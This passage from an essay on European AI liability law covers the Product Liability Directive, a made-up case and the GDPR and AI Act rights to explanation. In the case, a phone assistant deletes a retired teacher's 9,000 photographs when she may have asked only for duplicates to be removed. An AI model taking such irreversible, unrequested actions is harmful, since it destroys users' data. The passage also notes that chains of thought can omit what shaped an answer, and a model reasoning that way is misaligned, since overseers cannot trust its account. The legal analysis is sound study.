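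Another defence is that the defect arose only after the product reached the market. The manufacturer cannot use this defence if the cause was within its control and was either a software update or the lack of an update needed for safety. A company whose changes to a model cause a defect therefore cannot avoid liability by showing that the original version was safe.

### Who can claim, and for what

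Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes professional data and property used exclusively for professional purposes. Because Hugging Face is a company, it could not have used these rules against OpenAI after the July attack.

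The directive does not cover purely financial losses either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses their money. Moffatt's claim for an airfare would fail under the directive, as would a claim for lost wages by the bookkeeper. If the screening firm's model emailed her application to a stranger, the data would still be intact, so she would have to rely on data protection law, which has its own right to compensation.

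Courts have also yet to settle whether a chatbot's wrong advice can make it a defective product. In 2021, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it had printed a harmful health tip, and the new directive's preamble states that information is not a product. A manufacturer could argue that a chatbot's dangerous medical answer is only information, and the patient could reply that the defect is in the software that produced it.

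The directive also depends on national laws, which were due by 9 December 2026. Germany's new law covers apps, other software and AI systems from that date (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. Directives do not normally create duties between private parties by themselves, so Austrian claimants may have to rely for a while on the old law, which courts would interpret in line with the directive as far as possible.

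A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault, including some that the product rules leave out. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that the Commission said national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight. Brando Benifei, one of the parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, objects that fines under that law punish companies without compensating victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation.

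In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right opposed more regulation. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants the new rules to cover testing and development too. That would address a gap in the Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer is not liable if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service.

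### A claim for deleted photographs

An invented case shows how these rules would work. In 2027, a German company starts selling a phone assistant under its own name, built on another developer's language model. A retired teacher asks the assistant to free up space. It deletes 9,000 family photographs, and a specialist charges her €2,400 to recover half. She says she asked the assistant to remove duplicates. The company says she must have told it to delete everything.

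The directive covers her loss because the photographs were private data. She can recover the specialist's fee, while compensation for her distress depends on national law. She can claim against the company, which presents itself as the manufacturer and is also liable for defective components it builds into its product. The developer is also liable if a defect in the model made the assistant defective. She can sue either or both for the full amount, and the companies cannot use their terms of service to avoid liability.

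The teacher therefore needs evidence of what she asked the assistant to do, but she does not need to know why it deleted her photographs.

| Evidence of her request | Probable result |
|---|---|
| The log shows that she asked only for duplicates to go | She wins, because the malfunction is obvious |
| The log shows that she chose "delete everything" and confirmed a clear warning | She loses, or gets less because of her own fault |
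| The company has the log but defies an order to disclose it | The court presumes a defect, and the company has to disprove it |
| The company no longer has the log, but she has a screenshot of her request | She probably wins |
| Neither side has a record | She probably loses |

In the last case, the company's good test results could count against her. Suppose that, among a million users, 100 lose their photographs because the assistant malfunctions, and another 200 lose them by giving the wrong instruction, which they later misremember. Without other evidence, the probability that a malfunction caused her loss is one in three. She has not shown that a defect is likely, so the presumption for excessively difficult cases does not help her.

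The duty to disclose covers only evidence the defendant has, so a company that keeps no logs may do better than one that keeps them and refuses to disclose them. A national court might draw an adverse inference from the missing log, as the tribunal did against Air Canada, but the directive does not require it to. A legislature could close this gap by requiring logs for any agent that can take irreversible actions, and by presuming a defect if the company did not keep them.

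If the teacher wins, the cause matters to both companies, because the one that paid her may try to recover the money from the developer. Suppose engineers replay her request 200 times, and the assistant deletes originals in 30 runs with the company's system prompt but in only 2 with a neutral prompt. The developer can then argue that the defect came from the company's design, which is a defence for component makers. If the developer has retired that version of the model, neither side can run the test, and the company may be unable to recover the money.

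It is better for the two companies to bear the uncertainty than for the teacher to bear it, because they can agree in advance how long to keep logs and old versions of the model, and who pays if nobody can establish the cause. The teacher had no chance to negotiate those terms.

### The right to an explanation

The bookkeeper, whose losses the product rules do not cover, may be able to demand an explanation instead. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

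A mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information that indicated very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she was entitled to a better explanation, but she was still trying to enforce that ruling when the case reached the CJEU.

The CJEU held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, and complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. For this kind of profiling, it could be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority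 or court, which decides how much she may see.

The CJEU's standard is hard to meet with a language model, but not impossible. The screening firm could not meet it by publishing the model's weights. A reason the model generated after scoring the bookkeeper would also be inadequate on its own, because it might not describe what the model had done. A counterfactual test would be more useful, because the firm could tell her that her application reaches the cut-off in 12% of runs, compared with 45% when a job fills the career gap. She could then explain the gap and contest the decision. She would also learn that chance had played a part, which might be another reason to object.

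The GDPR right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the credit agency SCHUFA, described by Mondaq, the CJEU held that producing a score can be such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. An employer that interviews nobody below 60 seems to rely on the score in this way. But if a recruiter really reconsiders every application, the right may not apply. A company could therefore add a nominal human check to avoid explaining its system, which would create one of Elish's crumple zones.

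Article 86 of the AI Act addresses part of this problem. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so it can apply even when a human has some involvement. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the person affected can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The bookkeeper could learn that the employer had relied on a score of 41 and a cut-off of 60. It is less certain that she could learn what lowered the score, because an employer might describe the system's role without explaining its output. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which would usually require giving the reasons for the score.

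Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026. Because the right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, an employer could argue that it owes none until the postponed high-risk rules start in December 2027. The employer is also the party least likely to know how the model works, so it would need a contract that obliges the screening firm to help.

### Whether accountability needs an explanation

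A company can still be accountable for an opaque model, because Bovens's definition requires an actor to explain and justify its own conduct, which here includes the company's tests, warnings and decision to release the model. Air Canada could have described how it checked its chatbot without knowing how the chatbot produced the answer. Some people use the same definition to argue that opacity defeats accountability. Their best argument is that a company that pays compensation but cannot say what went wrong has given no account, and nobody can be confident that it will prevent the next failure. But if a company cannot even account for its own conduct, the reason is usually poor records or secrecy rather than the nature of neural networks.

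Others argue that liability and outcome testing make explanation largely unnecessary. A court can compensate the teacher, and a paired test can prove discrimination, without anyone tracing the model's computation. A company that must pay for failures also has a reason to find and fix their causes, and can do so more easily than an outsider.

This is persuasive when victims can see the harm and the law covers it. It is much weaker for the bookkeeper, who cannot see how the service treats others and whose losses the product rules exclude. The incentive can also be too weak. If the photo assistant causes a €2,400 loss once in 100,000 uses, full compensation costs the company 2.4 cents per use. If only one victim in ten claims, it costs about a quarter of a cent, and the company may prefer to pay rather than investigate. Even after compensation is paid, a rejected applicant may still not know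 what to contest, and engineers may not know which repair would work.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in 2018 that transparency can mislead. People may see the inside of a system without understanding it, and an organisation can disclose so much that the important facts are hard to find. Disclosure can also shift the work of holding a company to account onto individuals who have no power to change anything. Examples from language models include chains of thought that omit what influenced the answer and system cards of more than 200 pages. The CJEU showed a similar concern when it refused to accept a formula as an explanation.

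This criticism's main weakness is that withholding information does not help either. An opponent can at least test a misleading document, and a false statement in it may become evidence against the company. The teacher, who had no log or screenshot, had nothing to test. Ananny and Crawford's argument is therefore a better reason for giving a court or regulator specific records it can question than for disclosing less.
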